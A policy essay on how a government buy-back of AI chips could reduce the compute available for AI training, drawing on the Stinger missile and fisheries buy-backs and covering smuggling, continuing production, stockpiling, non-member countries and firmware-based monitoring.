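In the 1980s, the United States gave Afghan groups fighting the Soviet army several hundred Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that can shoot down aircraft. It tried to buy them back after the Soviet withdrawal in 1989. Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* reports that the United States recovered only a few dozen, despite offering $100,000 or more for each.

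StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) blames the buyer for raising the black-market price, but it is a short news item and gives no prices. Dawn's *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing* cites an unnamed participant who put the American price at $65,000 in the early 1990s and $120,000 after September 2001. The second figure is nearly double the first, but a decade and the start of another war separate them, and the first does not fit well with the Small Arms Survey's account. The stronger lesson is that most of the missiles stayed in Afghanistan despite a very high price.

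A buyer could make matters worse. If holders know that a rich government badly wants what they have, they can expect a better offer next year. Buying back chips carries a further risk because factories are still making them. A smuggler who sold 100 H100s to the government at a high price could use the money to divert another 100, whereas nobody in Afghanistan could manufacture another Stinger.

A closed list of serial numbers would prevent the government from paying for that second shipment. Holders would lose money by waiting if the price fell each month until a final date. The government also has to keep to its schedule, because holders who saw a single extension at a higher price would learn to wait for another.

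### New production against the existing stock

Even without leakage of these kinds, chip factories would keep adding to the stock as the programme reduced it. They made about 20 to 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than half of the existing stock. The table shows how long they would take to replace the chips a government had bought, starting from 23 million a year. The last column uses Epoch AI's finding that sales double every nine months.

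| Chips bought | Share of stock | Cost at $17,500 each | Days of output, level production | Days of output, growing production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1% | $7 billion | 6 | 6 |
| 2 million | 5% | $35 billion | 32 | 31 |
| 4 million | 10% | $70 billion | 63 | 59 |
| 20 million | 50% | $350 billion | 317 | 233 |
| 40 million | 100% | $700 billion | 635 | 378 |

Spending $70 billion on a tenth of the world's chips would therefore set the total back by about two months. Most of the new chips would not count as R, because companies would have bought them anyway. Net removal could be close to 4 million chips, but the world would still have more chips by spring than before the buy-back. A government that wants less computing power than today, not just less than there would otherwise have been, has to limit production. Keeping the number of chips constant through purchases alone would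 cost about $400 billion a year.

Production is the easiest part to watch. Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than tracking those already sold. The website If Anyone Builds It suggests inspecting the factories that make high-bandwidth memory and processors, then following the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. According to the site, perhaps only two or three plants can run the process that makes most AI chips. These plants also make chips for phones, but inspectors could recognise the AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits.

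Its draft treaty would let production continue under this supervision, because new chips are useful for permitted work. If inspectors could not prevent smuggling, the fallback would be to ban new AI chips completely. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to confirm they had closed or were making something else.

### Stockpiling before the start

Companies that expect production to stop have a reason to buy chips now. Under the earlier assumptions, a halt alone would raise the value of an H100 from $22,700 to $47,700. A trader who saw a one-in-five chance of a halt would value the chip at $27,700 and order more. Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023, when they feared that Washington would tighten its export controls, as it did that October.

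If governments also banned large training runs, an H100 would be worth about $17,400, less than it is today, so hoarding chips would no longer be profitable. Governments could discourage speculators by announcing the buy-back and the ban together. The announcement would not deter a state or company that wanted chips for secret training, and might even prompt it to buy them.

Repeated purchases cause another problem. Clark, Munro and colleagues examine what happens when boat owners expect a fishing buy-back in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* explains that buy-backs can signal that the government will always limit owners' losses, which makes new boats a safer investment. It also cites anecdotal evidence that boat owners in Norway dropped a plan to fund a buy-back themselves once they learned that public money was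 available.

Chip owners would have good reason to expect a second buy-back, because better algorithms may force the government to lower its limit of 16 H100s. Someone allowed to keep 16 might buy up to that number in the hope of selling them to the government later. Excluding chips bought after a fixed date from every future round would remove this incentive. But Clark and colleagues doubt that even changing how governments divide up fishing rights would fully solve the same problem with fishing boats, so a government should expect some owners to bet that it will not keep to the date.

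The car programme's one-year ownership rule worked because states register cars, and a government computer system checked each car's eligibility. No such register exists for chips. The best substitute is the manufacturer's shipping date for each serial number, because Nvidia's records are harder for a seller to forge than a reseller's invoice. Officials could also compare each customer's recent orders with earlier years and visit customers whose purchases had jumped.

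A cut-off date rules out payment for newer chips but does not stop factories from making them. If six months passed between the announcement and the first controls, factories would make another 11.5 million H100-equivalents, adding 29% to the stock that could be used to train models. Governments would do better to control shipments from the day of the announcement, allowing new chips to go only to registered data centres. Even before any agreement, Barnett would limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large cloud companies instead.

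### Countries outside the scheme

A buy-back in only some countries could also move chips and training to others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might take a couple of years to reach the same point.

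They expect an American and Chinese coalition to attract nearly all other countries, using access to AI infrastructure, promises of security and, if necessary, sanctions. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website would allow members to buy chips and forbid sales to everyone else, which would give countries a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would be watching, but members could end those rentals too.

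Cutting outsiders off from chips would make smuggling more profitable. US export controls bar exports of A100s to China, and after a crackdown on smuggling, used ones sold there for up to about $10,000 each, well above the roughly $5,800 that a programme paying by capacity would offer. Members would need to ban exports of used chips before making the offer, and customs officers would have to check shipments of old servers as carefully as new ones.

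Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few uncooperative countries. However, tracking could become infeasible if those countries had enough untracked hardware. The number of untracked chips matters as well as their share of the total. The number in smaller countries is growing fast, although most of the world's capacity is still in American data centres.

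He also distinguishes widespread ownership, which might be effectively irreversible, from chips in hidden facilities, which would be easier to recover, though only with strong political support. A government that had hidden 300,000 H100s in ten buildings could reveal them all with one decision, whereas recovering the same chips from 20,000 owners with 15 each would take 20,000 separate searches or sales.

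Chips scattered among many small owners are harder to collect than chips in one large hidden site, but not necessarily more dangerous today. One hidden building with 30,000 H100s, running at half of peak speed, could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about eight months, which a set of 15 could never do in practice. However, better algorithms and methods for training on scattered chips would make small sets more dangerous each year without making them easier to collect. This is a reason to begin with small owners early, even though their chips matter least at first.

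### Monitoring instead of purchase

Many of these problems arise because the government pays for chips. If it instead limited production and monitored existing chips where they were, owners would have no sale proceeds to reinvest and nobody would make chips to sell to the programme. This would also cost far less. PauseAI sets out such a plan, with no purchases. Governments would have chip designers write firmware that works only with a licence, and would create an authority to hold the cryptographic keys. They would also list every company and data centre with AI chips and get them all to install the firmware.

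This case is strong for large data centres, which hold most of the computing power and are hard to hide. But a government could not count on wear to replace a buy-back, though some people take the case further and argue that old chips would disappear by themselves once production stopped. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the working life of an AI chip as typically only a few years, but owners mostly retire chips because better ones arrive, and a halt to production would remove that reason. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year that one study measured, fewer than 5% would break in ten years, although the rate would probably rise with age.

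Monitoring also requires the authorities to know who has the chips. Someone with 20 undeclared H100s will not answer a request to install new firmware, and the threat of a fine is weak if inspectors do not know where to look. Payment gives that person a reason to come forward. Buying every chip in clusters of under 1,000 would cost at most about 5% as much as buying the world's whole stock.

The Stinger case suggests that money will not persuade the most determined holders to sell. A group that has hidden chips to train a forbidden model will not sell them for $17,500 each, or perhaps for any price. But it may also need more chips, and would probably try to buy them from small owners with no strong plans for theirs. If the government had already bought those chips and production was under control, the group would have far fewer places to find them.
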